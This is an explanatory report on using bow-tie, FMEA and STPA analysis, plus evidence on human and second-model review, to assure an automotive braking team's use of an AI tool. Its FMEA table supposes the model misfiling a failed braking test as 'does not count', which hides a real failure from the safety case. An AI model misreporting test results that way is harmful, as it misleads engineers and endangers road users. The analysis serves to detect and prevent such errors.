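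Johnson and colleagues propose regular reviews that cover known problems every time and examine the other controls in rotation, for example over 12 months. Reviewers must also check whether work can safely continue while a control isn't working. When the log format breaks the braking team's impact-speed script, the test tools lead should mark the script red on both lines. The team should then stop accepting the model's "passed" verdicts until the script works again or engineers have read those logs themselves.

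## What do FMEA and STPA add to the bow-tie?

A bow-tie contains only the causes that the team thought of, and the method does little to help them find more. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) both provide a way to search for causes. In an FMEA, the team goes through a process step by step and asks how each step could go wrong. In an STPA, the team works out who or what gives commands to whom, then asks when a command would be dangerous and what information the sender might lack.

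### FMEA: one step at a time

Manufacturers use a design FMEA to examine the parts of a product and a process FMEA to examine the steps in making it. A process FMEA fits the braking team's work with its AI tool because that work is a process that produces an assurance record.

The team first writes down every step, including those that don't use the model. For the hazard list, an engineer describes the braking function and the model drafts a list from that description. A second engineer writes a list without seeing the draft, a third merges the two, and an analyst compares the result with a catalogue of driving situations. For the logs, an engineer exports them, the model sorts them, a script rechecks the passes, and engineers read the rest. For each step, the team asks how it could fail (the failure mode), what would follow (the effect) and why it might fail (the cause).

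An FMEA also separates two kinds of measure that a bow-tie groups on its left side. In the table below, a current control makes the failure less likely, and detection is how the team would notice the failure afterwards.

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Current control | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model drafts the hazard list | List omits hard braking while towing | No requirement or test covers trailers; a car with a caravan may jackknife | Description of the function does not mention towing | None | Second engineer's list; comparison with the catalogue |
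| Third engineer merges the two lists | Engineer deletes hard braking while towing as a duplicate of hard braking with nothing in the way | Same as above | The two entries have almost the same wording | Instruction to keep entries separate if the driving situation differs | Comparison with the catalogue |
| Model sorts the test logs | Model files a late-braking run under "does not count" | A real failure disappears from the evidence, and the safety case overstates how well the car brakes | Camera signal dropped out briefly, and the model treats this as a fault in the test | Prompt lists the permitted reasons for discarding a run | Engineers read every log in this category |

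The first row has no current control because both of the bow-tie's controls against an omission act after the model has left the hazard out. An easy addition would be a form on which the engineer lists the car's configurations, such as a trailer, a roof box or a full load, before running the model. The Fraunhofer IKS tool in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* has a similar checkpoint before it proposes any hazards.

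The merge in the second row is part of a preventive control on the bow-tie, which is probably why nobody considered it a source of error. If the second engineer thinks of the trailer and the third deletes it while tidying up, the merge removes a hazard that had already been identified.

The bow-tie also has no line for the third row, in which the model files a failed test under "does not count". It does cover failed tests filed as passed, but the impact-speed script rechecks only the passes, so it would miss a failure filed under "does not count". Engineers do read those logs, but the diagram doesn't show this check, and a manager looking for savings might cut it without realising that anything depends on it.

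FMEA has its own weakness, because each row covers only one failure. The deletion in the second row does harm only if the analyst's comparison with the catalogue also fails, and the table has no row for both failures together. If the same deadline makes both engineers hurry, the combination may be much more likely than a reader would expect from either row.

### Why the scores can mislead

Many FMEA forms ask for three scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Severity rates how bad the effect would be. Occurrence rates how often the failure happens, and detection rates how likely the checks are to miss it. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN):

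*RPN* = *S* × *O* × *D*

Suppose the team gives the misfiled log a 10 for severity, a 3 for occurrence and a 2 for detection, for an RPN of 60. Wrong dates on test summaries score 3, 6 and 5, for an RPN of 90. If the team works in order of RPN, it would correct the dates before dealing with a failure that could injure someone.

The deeper problem is that these scores are ordinal. They put things in order but do not measure how far apart they are. An occurrence score of 4 means "more often than 2", which could be twice as often or a hundred times as often, yet multiplication treats it as exactly twice. The next table compares two failures of equal severity, with invented rates behind the scores:

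| | Occurrence | Detection | RPN at severity 10 | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 2 (1 in 10,000 items) | 6 (checks miss 80%) | 120 | 8 in 100,000 items |
| Failure B | 4 (1 in 1,000 items) | 4 (checks miss 2%) | 160 | 2 in 100,000 items |

Failure B has the higher RPN, but four times as many errors of type A reach the assurance record. The 2019 FMEA handbook from the American and German automotive associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN with tables that assign a high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores and give severity the most weight. The tables avoid the multiplication, but the team still has to supply the scores.

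The detection score for an omission is mostly guesswork, because the team cannot count the hazards its checks missed. Suppose the second engineer and the analyst added 12 missing hazards over the past year. If another 3 got past them, they catch 80% of omissions. If another 28 did, they catch 30%. The team's records look the same in both cases, perhaps until there is an accident. The row's priority depends largely on this guess. With severity at 10 and occurrence at 5, a detection score of 3 gives an RPN of 150 and a score of 8 gives 400.

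The team can get some evidence for the detection score by deleting known hazards from a finished list and counting how many the reviewers restore. But somebody has already thought of every hazard deleted this way, and the trailer case was hard to catch because nobody had thought of it. The occurrence score also depends on omissions that nobody saw, so "unknown" is the most accurate entry in both columns. If the form accepts only numbers, the team can enter 10 for detection and note why, so that an optimistic guess does not lower the row's priority.

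The misfiled log is much easier to score. The team can add 100 known failures to a batch, count how many the model files under "does not count", and then count how many of those the engineers find.

### STPA: commands and feedback

FMEA looks for failures. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* illustrates this with a household smoke alarm. The alarm keeps going off when there is no fire, so the resident stops trusting it and disables it. When a fire starts, nobody gets a warning, although no part of the alarm has broken.

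An STPA has four steps. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a control structure, which shows each controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it gets. They look for unsafe control actions and write a constraint to rule out each one. Finally, they work out scenarios that explain why a controller might give an unsafe command.

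For the braking team, the loss is an injury caused by an unsafe design that passed its safety assessment. The hazard is an assurance record that contains a false, incomplete or unsupported claim. This state follows the bow-tie's top event. The control structure has five controllers, including the release gate, which is the part of the record system that lets an item into the assurance record once the required checks are complete.

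| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager | Sets the time for reviews; orders rechecks | Number of items accepted; number of errors that reviewers report |
| Engineer | Gives the model a task; corrects the output | The model's output |
| Model | Adds hazards to the draft; assigns verdicts to logs | The prompt and the input files |
| Reviewer | Accepts items; rejects items | The engineer's submission and the source documents |
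| Release gate | Holds items; admits items to the record | Whether someone has marked each check as complete |

The model counts as a controller because its verdicts determine which logs the engineers read. The release gate receives very little feedback, only a record that someone ticked a box, with no information about how carefully that person did the check.

Every controller acts on a process model, which is STPA's term for the controller's picture of the situation. The release gate's process model is a row of ticked boxes, and the project manager's is a belief about how reliable the AI tool and its reviewers are. A controller whose process model is out of date can issue a command that was once sensible but is now dangerous.

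The team now considers four ways each command could be unsafe. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* takes them from the *STPA Handbook*, the method's standard guide. A controller may fail to give a needed command, or give an unsafe one. It may also give a command too early, too late or in the wrong order, or let it last too long or stop too soon. With ten commands, the team has 40 questions to answer. One answer of each type follows.

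| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Project manager does not order a recheck of earlier verdicts after the log sorter misses a known failure | When the sorter misses a known failure, the project manager must order a recheck of every verdict since its last successful test |
| Given when unsafe | Reviewer rejects a real hazard as one of the model's inventions | The reviewer must record a reason for rejecting a hazard, and an engineer who knows the function must agree |
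| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Release gate admits the hazard list before the third engineer has merged the two versions | The gate must hold the list until the merge and the comparison with the catalogue are complete |
| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Engineer stops correcting verdicts partway through the "does not count" logs, after a long run of correct ones | The gate must hold the batch until the engineer has entered a verdict on every log in this category |

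The first entry exposes a gap in the bow-tie's test with known failures, a control that had looked sound. The test protects only the next batch. If the supplier changed the model halfway through the previous batch, the record already contains verdicts from the changed model, and nothing on the left of the diagram prompts anyone to look at them again.

In the second entry, a person removes the model's correct answer. The bow-tie doesn't cover this, because every cause on it involves a wrong or incomplete output. Much as with the smoke alarm, a reviewer who has struck out 40 far-fetched hazards may not give the next one much thought, even if it is the trailer case. This is a small-scale example of the unwarranted rejection that Thomas and Wagner count as a risk.

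### Feedback that never reaches the reviewer

When the team looks for the causes of an unsafe command, it often finds that the controller's feedback was missing or misleading. The reviewer in the control structure sees each submission and its sources, but nobody tells her later whether her decision was right.

Suppose the reviewer accepts 400 claims in a year. The independent assessor finds that six are false, and the safety case lead withdraws and corrects them. By then the reviewer is working on something else, and she doesn't hear about it. As far as she knows, all 400 claims were sound, so she has no reason to change how she reads and some reason to trust the model more. If all six claims lost the same qualifier, such as "on a dry road", she will probably miss the same omission next year.

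On the bow-tie, this looks like a success because both recovery controls worked. The assessor found the errors, and the lead corrected them. An FMEA would probably miss the problem too, because its table covers only the steps in the team's process, and telling the reviewer about a correction is not one of them. In the control structure, the gap is visible when someone asks what feedback the reviewer gets about her past decisions. A suitable constraint would be that anyone who corrects an item the reviewer accepted must send her the correction, with the original claim and its source, before she starts another batch.

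The project manager does get feedback, but the falling error count that led to shorter reviews in the earlier example is easy to misread. Suppose reviewers used to report 20 errors a month and now report 10, while the share of deliberately inserted errors they catch has fallen from 80% to 40%. If they catch real errors at the same rates, the drafts contained about 25 errors a month before (20 / 0.8) and still do (10 / 0.4), but the number that get through has tripled from about 5 a month to 15. The constraint is that the manager must never receive the count of reported errors without the latest catch rate.

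What an STPA can find is limited by its control structure. The braking team left out the model's supplier, who can replace the model at any time. If the team had drawn the supplier as a controller, it would have noticed at once that it gets no reliable notice when the supplier replaces the model. Qi and colleagues point out that STPA, like other forms of safety analysis, becomes very complex for modern systems and depends on the analysts' opinions, so different analysts can reach inconsistent results.

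### What Fraunhofer's analysis recommends

In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) also propose measures against the risks that their STPA identified in the tool's behaviour and in people's interaction with it. Their proposals include validation practices and training for engineers, and they consider careful human oversight necessary because a language model's output can vary.

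Training and validation are sensible proposals, but neither would yet count as a control on the bow-tie. Training is a safeguard, and validation needs a defined comparison and a response to any mismatch. Training would have helped the reviewer who never heard about her six mistakes only if someone had used those mistakes as training material. Zafar and colleagues call for empirical research into whether their measures work in practice, so a team that adopts them should treat them as untested.

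### A tool that analysed itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published by Iowa State University researchers in July 2026, describes an AI tool that drafts STPAs, and an STPA of that tool. The researchers treated AI-assisted safety tools as a system with five controllers: the language model, a set of automatic checks, a component that compares the answers of several models, a gate that controls which reports may leave the tool, and an engineer on call. The hazards they found include someone emailing a report with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

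The researchers put the tool's 29 principles into the model's instructions. Twenty-one concern the output. For example, the model must consider all four types of unsafe control action for every command, not invent standards, give every constraint a measurable condition, and ask the engineer what is missing. The other 8 concern governance, meaning the controls around the model, such as logging each call, recording the model version, blocking the export of a report that fails the automatic checks, and treating the system description as data even if it contains instructions.

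The braking team could copy one feature of the tool's design in a spreadsheet. An ordinary program, rather than the model, creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type. The model must fill in each blank or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a type unnoticed. A command that is missing from the control structure still gets no blank. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself, it filled in all 156 blanks and marked none as inapplicable. The analysis may have been thorough, but models may also tend to fill in any form they are given. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* warns that a long, fluent list can create an illusion of completeness, and a table with no empty cells could easily have the same effect.

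#### The 20 probes

To test whether the principles change the tool's behaviour, the researchers wrote 20 short requests designed to provoke bad answers, such as an invented citation, a skipped type or an overconfident verdict. They ran each request three times under each of five sets of instructions and scored each of the 300 answers from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe).

| Instructions | Result |
|---|---|
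| None | Mean score 1.03 |
| General principles of being helpful, harmless and honest | Mean score 1.05 |
| The 21 output principles | Mean score 1.85 |
| General and output principles | 3.6% above the output principles alone; not statistically significant |
| General, output and governance principles | 4.3% below the same set without governance principles; not statistically significant |

The rise from 1.03 to 1.85 is large. The researchers did not use the probes to write the principles, but the probes provoke the same faults that the principles forbid, such as inventing a standard. The experiment therefore shows that specific instructions are much better than general ones at preventing specific faults, but not that the tool finds more real hazards. The scoring rules also reflect the researchers' own view of what is safe, and no practising safety engineers scored the answers independently.

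The governance principles brought no measurable gain. The paper's explanation is that a single question and answer does not involve the call log or the export gate. This is reasonable, but it means the probes provide no evidence for these principles. A fairer test would send the tool a report with known errors and check whether the gate stopped it.

#### Recovering the principles

In another experiment, the tool analysed its own design, and a program searched the resulting hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints for keywords associated with each principle. When the tool used a strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the search found keywords for all 8 governance principles and 18 of the 21 output principles. With a weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it found keywords for 3 governance principles and 12 output principles. The paper concludes that a capable model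 can derive the governance principles from the tool's design.

This conclusion goes too far, because the models' instructions in these runs already contained all eight principles, and most of the principles specified which unsafe control action to write about. The difference between the pairs may mainly show that stronger models follow long instructions better. The same objection applies to a second tool, a code-review assistant, for which the strong pair again mentioned all eight principles.

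Better evidence comes from a run in which the weaker pair had no principles in its instructions and still mentioned six of the eight. Models can evidently raise some of these hazards without being given them. The strong pair was not tested this way, so its score without the answers in its instructions is unknown.

The same comparison failed to reproduce an earlier result. In an exploratory run, mentions of the governance principles had jumped to all eight only when the instructions contained the full set. When the researchers repeated the experiment with settings meant to reduce randomness, the jump disappeared. The full set produced three mentions, fewer than the six from the run with no principles. Over three repeats, the averages were 3.0 with the full set and 4.7 with no principles, and the paper attributes most of the variation to noise. A good result from a single test is therefore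 weak evidence that a prompt works.

Keyword matching measures what an analysis mentions, so an analysis can contain "audit log" and still get the hazard wrong, or describe the right hazard in terms the search does not include. When the researchers described the same tool in 490 words instead of 227, mentions of the governance principles rose from three to eight, although the tool had no new components. A 66-word description produced four. They also used another model to judge whether each principle was present, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with the keyword search (a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

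Finding out whether the hazard analysis improved would require a blind comparison in which experts count the valid hazards and omissions in analyses written with and without the principles. Until someone does this, the braking team can use the 29 principles as a checklist but should not cite the scores as proof that a control works.

### What each method finds, misses and costs

The following comparison comes from how the methods work, since none of the studies described here tried all three on the same AI-assisted workflow.

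| Method | Finds | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bow-tie | Causes with weak controls or none | Causes nobody thought of; feedback loops; shared dependencies | Lowest at first, but every control needs an owner and regular tests |
| FMEA | Failures in ordinary steps, such as merging two lists | Combinations of failures; steps that should exist but do not | Rises with the number of steps; scoring takes time and adds little for omissions |
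| STPA | Commands that are unsafe in some situations; missing or misleading feedback | Anyone or anything left out of the control structure; how likely each scenario is | Highest; four questions for every command, and analysts who know the method |

An AI tool can do part of an STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes giving GPT-4o a picture of the whole control structure, along with the losses and hazards, so that it can link each new entry to them. An earlier approach supplied only one command at a time. If a team uses such a tool to analyse its own use of AI, the analysis should also cover the use of that tool.

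If the braking team has time for only one method besides the bow-tie, the choice depends on the task. Log sorting is a sequence of separate steps whose errors the team can count, so an FMEA is likely to find most of the important problems. For the hazard list, the team should choose STPA, because an omission gets through when several people each believe that someone else's check will catch it.

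## Do human review and a second model work as checks?

The two most obvious controls on an AI tool are an engineer who reviews its output and a second model that checks it. Experiments show human reviewers catch some errors, but reviewers sometimes replace a correct judgement with the tool's wrong one, and they tend to search where the tool has already searched. A second model can raise points the first one missed, but both may miss the same things. How well either control works depends heavily on how the team arranges the work.

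### How people respond to wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), in its summary of the research, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes: errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, as in the trailer case. Experiments with clinicians mostly measure errors of commission, because a researcher only has to plant a wrong answer and see who adopts it.

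One of the largest effects comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

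*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert gave up a correct judgement for the system's wrong one. This figure is consistent with the radiology result, because the 560 include every case in which the system was right. Overall, the system made the experts more accurate. Under a time limit, these reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the system. More experienced experts relied on it less.

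The same experiment measured anchoring, which is the pull of a suggested answer on a person's own. A common measure is the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

*I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. Suppose an engineer on the braking team estimates from a raw log that the car hit the target at 10 km/h. The model's summary gives 20 km/h, and she settles on 15 km/h. Her weight of advice is 0.5. That weight is reasonable if the adviser is independent and about as reliable as she is, but not if the model has misread the log. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, and general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk gave its advice a weight of about 0.54. In their own experiment, the system's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own estimate.

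An explanation from the tool does not reliably protect the reviewer from the tool's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This supports the control in the braking team's bow-tie that requires a source passage for every claim. That control does not help reviewers find a hazard the tool has omitted, because there is no passage to check.

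Effort also affects whether people correct an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. A record system that lets reviewers accept a claim with one click but requires a written justification to reject it would therefore encourage them to accept claims.

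Some studies find little or no automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Of the nine, five used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the three that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. Training may matter too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Military Academy cadets had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, after adjustment for trust in AI and other differences.

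Field evidence is also mildly reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The doctors evidently were not copying its text. But this test might not detect a doctor who considered fewer possibilities because of the chatbot.

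The braking team's reviewers are experts doing their own job, so the radiology figures probably overstate how often they would accept a false statement. This reasoning does not extend to omissions, and the best evidence on those comes from software.

### Developers who start from an AI review

In a code review, a developer reads a colleague's code and looks for faults before it becomes part of the product. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 experienced developers review them. For some reviews, the developers started without an existing review, and for others they started from one by ChatGPT. For a third group, they started from a review that the researchers had written to include every planted fault but presented as automatically generated.

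| Starting point | Median share of planted faults reported | Mean time | Different lines commented on, all reviews together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 56 minutes | 371 |
| Complete review | 100% | 57 minutes | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers who started from them found very few more. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised and mostly looked at the lines it had pointed to. Their final reviews listed more issues than the manual reviews, but the extra ones were minor. The serious faults that ChatGPT missed included a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16.

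The AI review did not reduce the number of planted faults that developers reported. But developers relied on ChatGPT for part of the search they would otherwise have done themselves, and their reviews became more alike. This is a disadvantage when a second reviewer is supposed to notice what the first one missed. The AI reviews saved no time, because developers had to read and check them. Confidence was about the same in all three groups, so a manager could not tell from a reviewer's confidence that anything was wrong. The experiment had only 24 reviews per group and used GPT-4, so the exact figures may not hold for current tools.

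Telling reviewers that a model wrote a text does not seem to solve the problem. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reviewing short Python files with planted faults. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, although human developers had written all the code. The label made reviewers slower but not more thorough. A label is useful for tracing an error later, but the braking team should not count it as a control.

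None of these experiments tested safety engineers on a hazard list. Developers can see the whole program, whereas safety engineers have to think of driving situations that may not appear in any document. I therefore expect a draft to influence safety engineers at least as strongly as developers, but nobody has measured this.

### The competence shadow

Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way a model's draft narrows what a reviewer thinks of, and he has turned the idea into formulas. Four mechanisms each leave the reviewer with only a fraction of her ability to find hazards that the model missed:

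| Mechanism | What happens | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking the listed items takes up 70% of the effort | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The engineer drops some hazards because the model did not list them | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Managers shorten the analysis because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

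Siddique multiplies the fractions and gets about 0.10. He calls these values illustrative. He chose them to be consistent with research on automation bias, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

He then compares four ways of combining people and AI. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 85 and the model would find 65. In the formulas, *q*<sub>h</sub> is 0.85, *q*<sub>AI</sub> is 0.65, and *Q* is the share of hazards on the final list.

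**Reviewing the AI's output.** The model writes the list, and one or more engineers review it. With *s* for the combined fraction of 0.10 and *k* for the number of reviewers,

*Q* = *q*<sub>AI</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>AI</sub>) × [1 − (1 − *s q*<sub>h</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>]

With one reviewer, this gives 0.68. The draft is missing 35 hazards. The engineer would have found about 30 of them working alone, but she finds 3 as a reviewer.

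**Independent analysis.** The engineers and the model each write a list without seeing the others', and a lead analyst merges them. The formula allows for blind spots that everyone shares:

*Q* = 1 − *ρb* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *q*<sub>h</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *q*<sub>AI</sub>)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the analysts, and *b* is the probability of a shared blind spot. Siddique uses *ρ* = 0.3, *b* = 0.4 and three engineers, and gets 0.88.

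When AI is used for support tasks only, engineers do all the safety reasoning, and the model fills in templates and cross-references. The only loss occurs when a task that looked clerical turns out to involve judgement. Siddique sets the probability of this at 3% and assumes it affects half of the hazards, so *Q* = 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5), or about 0.84.

**Human first, AI second.** The engineer completes her own list, then asks the model what is missing:

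*Q* = *q*<sub>h</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>h</sub>) × *a* × (1 − *v*) × *q*<sub>AI</sub>

She accepts a share *a* of the model's valid suggestions, here 0.7. The model's search is narrower by a factor *v*, here 0.3, because the model was given her list. The result is 0.90.

On these figures, the same model lowers the team's performance by 17 percentage points if the engineer reviews its draft and raises it by 5 if she works first. Siddique concludes that teams should focus on designing the collaboration rather than buying a better model.

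### Checking the model's arithmetic

The recalculations that follow use Siddique's formulas and values but are not in his paper. They change some of his results considerably.

According to Siddique, reviewing the AI's output is at least as good as an engineer working alone if the model finds 0.74 of the hazards or more. His own condition gives a higher threshold:

*q*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *q*<sub>h</sub>(1 − *s*) / (1 − *s q*<sub>h</sub>) = 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914 ≈ 0.84

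Putting 0.74 back into the formula for reviewing gives a final list with only 76% of the hazards, which confirms the discrepancy. A team that relied on the published threshold could approve a model that makes the team's analysis worse.

The figure of 0.88 for independent analysis is also hard to compare with the others, because it uses three engineers where they use one:

| | One engineer | Three engineers |
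|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the AI's output | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Independent analysis | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Human first, AI second | 0.90 | No formula given |

The formula for independent analysis gives 0.878 for three engineers without AI and 0.879 with the model. The AI adds about 0.15 percentage points, so nearly all the benefit comes from having three people.

The result for one engineer in independent analysis, 0.84, can't be right. She found 85% of the hazards herself, and the merged list contains everything she found, so it can't contain less than 85%. The formula counts the shared blind spots twice, since they are already part of the 15% she misses. If the model found nothing that she had missed, the true figure would be 0.85, and if their misses were unrelated, it would be about 0.95. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) assumes unrelated misses when it combines a person who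 finds 80% of hazards with an AI that finds 60% and gets 92%. That assumption is optimistic, since some hazards are hard for everyone to find.

How the calculations treat time matters most for the braking team. The calculation for reviewing cuts the engineer's time by 40%, but the one for working first doesn't, although time compression applies there too under Siddique's definition. With the same cut, working first drops from 0.90 to 0.67, slightly below reviewing. The two methods give equal results when the engineer has about 63% of the normal time. Working first is therefore a good control only if the team protects the time for it.

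The attention factor probably lowers the result too much. It assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of her effort on searching finds 30% as much, but people usually find the obvious hazards early. It also has the largest effect of any factor, lowering the result from 0.89 to 0.72 by itself.

The main warning still holds after these corrections. In the worked case, reviewing the draft is worse than working without AI whenever the engineer keeps less than about two-thirds of her ability to find what the model missed, so Siddique's value of 0.10 could be several times too low without changing the conclusion. But the warning depends on the model being weaker than the engineer. If the model finds more hazards than she would and she keeps its correct entries, the final list can't be worse than her own. The ranking of working first above independent analysis does not hold, because the two figures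 come from different numbers of people and a faulty formula.

The code-review experiment gives a rough check on the reviewer's fraction. Developers found 50% of the planted faults from scratch, ChatGPT's reviews contained 42%, and the combined reviews also reached 50%. These figures give a fraction of about 0.28 in Siddique's formula, compared with his 0.17 before time compression. Although the estimate is crude, because it mixes medians and means and because some faults may have been hard for both people and ChatGPT, it is well below two-thirds.

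### Does the order of work matter?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether clinicians do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answer. They had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. With conventional resources only, the average was 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most in practice, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

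This result may not count against letting the engineer work first, because the AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided clinicians. Siddique's formulas also favour starting from the AI's draft when the model is this much stronger than the person. If an engineer finds 85% of hazards, the model would have to find about 91% for reviewing its draft to be the better choice. It is unknown whether any current model does so on a real car. In the manufacturing trial by Fraunhofer IKS, the tool's hazard list was less complete than the experts', which suggests that having the engineer work first is safer for hazard identification.

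Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the clinicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. To avoid this, the braking team should have the model write its list without access to the engineer's, and compare the two afterwards.

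Engineers may dislike having to make their own judgment before reading the AI's draft. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), clinicians who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice found the advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw it immediately. They were also less willing to use the tool in daily work, although neither difference was statistically significant. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred an AI-generated review upfront to a tool they could question when they wished. If the order is only a recommendation, people will probably go back to reading the draft first.

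### A second model as reviewer

A second model doesn't get tired and can read far more than a person, which is an advantage in reviewing safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* gives the example of an air traffic control safety case that can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Human reviewers of such cases sometimes comment mainly on the presentation because working out the argument takes so long.

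The study, from November 2025, turned established review criteria into formal rules and used the rules to write prompts. It had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and assessed how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. Most models did relatively well, with DeepSeek-R1 first and GPT-4.1 second. However, the models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too generic to help the people developing the case. The study concludes that human reviewers still have to refine the results.

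None of the three measures shows what share of an argument's flaws a review finds. A review can be coherent and informative about the notation and still miss the assumption that makes the argument unsound. The study describes a four-stage process in which reviewers understand the argument, check its notation, check whether it is expressed fully enough, and then look for ways to defeat it. I would trust a model most to check the notation, because the rules are explicit, and least to look for ways to defeat the argument, which is the stage that matters most for safety.

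A second model can also defer to the first. *Trusting the Tool* reports that language models auditing code for security weaknesses defer to the results of a conventional analysis program when given them, and to some kinds of result more than others. The study tries several remedies that researchers have used with people, including making the model commit to a verdict before it sees the program's. Another model's answer could well have the same effect as a program's, so the braking team should give the second model the source documents but not the first model's conclusions.

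Bloomfield's comparison of defeaters from ChatGPT and Gemini Pro shows that a second model can add some that the first missed. Only Gemini's list included doubts about hand-written code, the initial state of the system and the logic of the assurance case itself, and only ChatGPT's included missing version control, misunderstandings among stakeholders and false confidence caused by tools. Bloomfield found that working with the two lists clarified his thinking. He also warns that the search for defeaters is "somewhat addictive" and can displace actual thinking, and that a long list can swamp the important ones.

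Bloomfield calls his fish-tagging estimate of what both models missed "not meaningful", though he thinks it hints at a workable approach. One difficulty is deciding what counts as the same defeater. For example, ChatGPT's output included a general warning that an abstract model of the system could hide real defects, while Gemini's included a claim that one specific model was unsafe. In the earlier example with lists of 25 and 24 defeaters, counting 5 matches instead of 10 would double the estimated total to 120.

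Shared training data is the more serious problem, because it can make the estimate far too low. The more alike the models are, the more their lists overlap, and the more complete the combined list appears. Suppose a safety case has 100 defeaters, each model finds 50, and 40 of these are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 62. The models have found 60 between them, so the team would conclude that only two or three remain, when there are 40 left.

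For this reason, agreement between two models is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Disagreement is more useful because it gives an engineer something specific to investigate. A model from another supplier is better than a second run of the same one, and giving the two models different source material may help even more. For example, the braking team could give the first model the description of the function and the second a set of accident reports involving trailers, roof loads and bad roads.

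### Writing the controls so that the team can test them

The braking team's bow-tie already includes a second engineer who lists hazards without seeing the draft. A testable version of this control also has to state the order of work, the time allowed and how the team measures the result. It could read:

The project plan reserves 16 hours for the second engineer to write a hazard list from the description of the function. The model drafts its own list from the same description, without access to the engineer's list. The record system shows the engineer the model's draft only after the engineer's list is complete and locked. A third engineer merges the two lists and records where each hazard came from. Twice a year, the safety manager tests the procedure using a model's draft with hazards removed.

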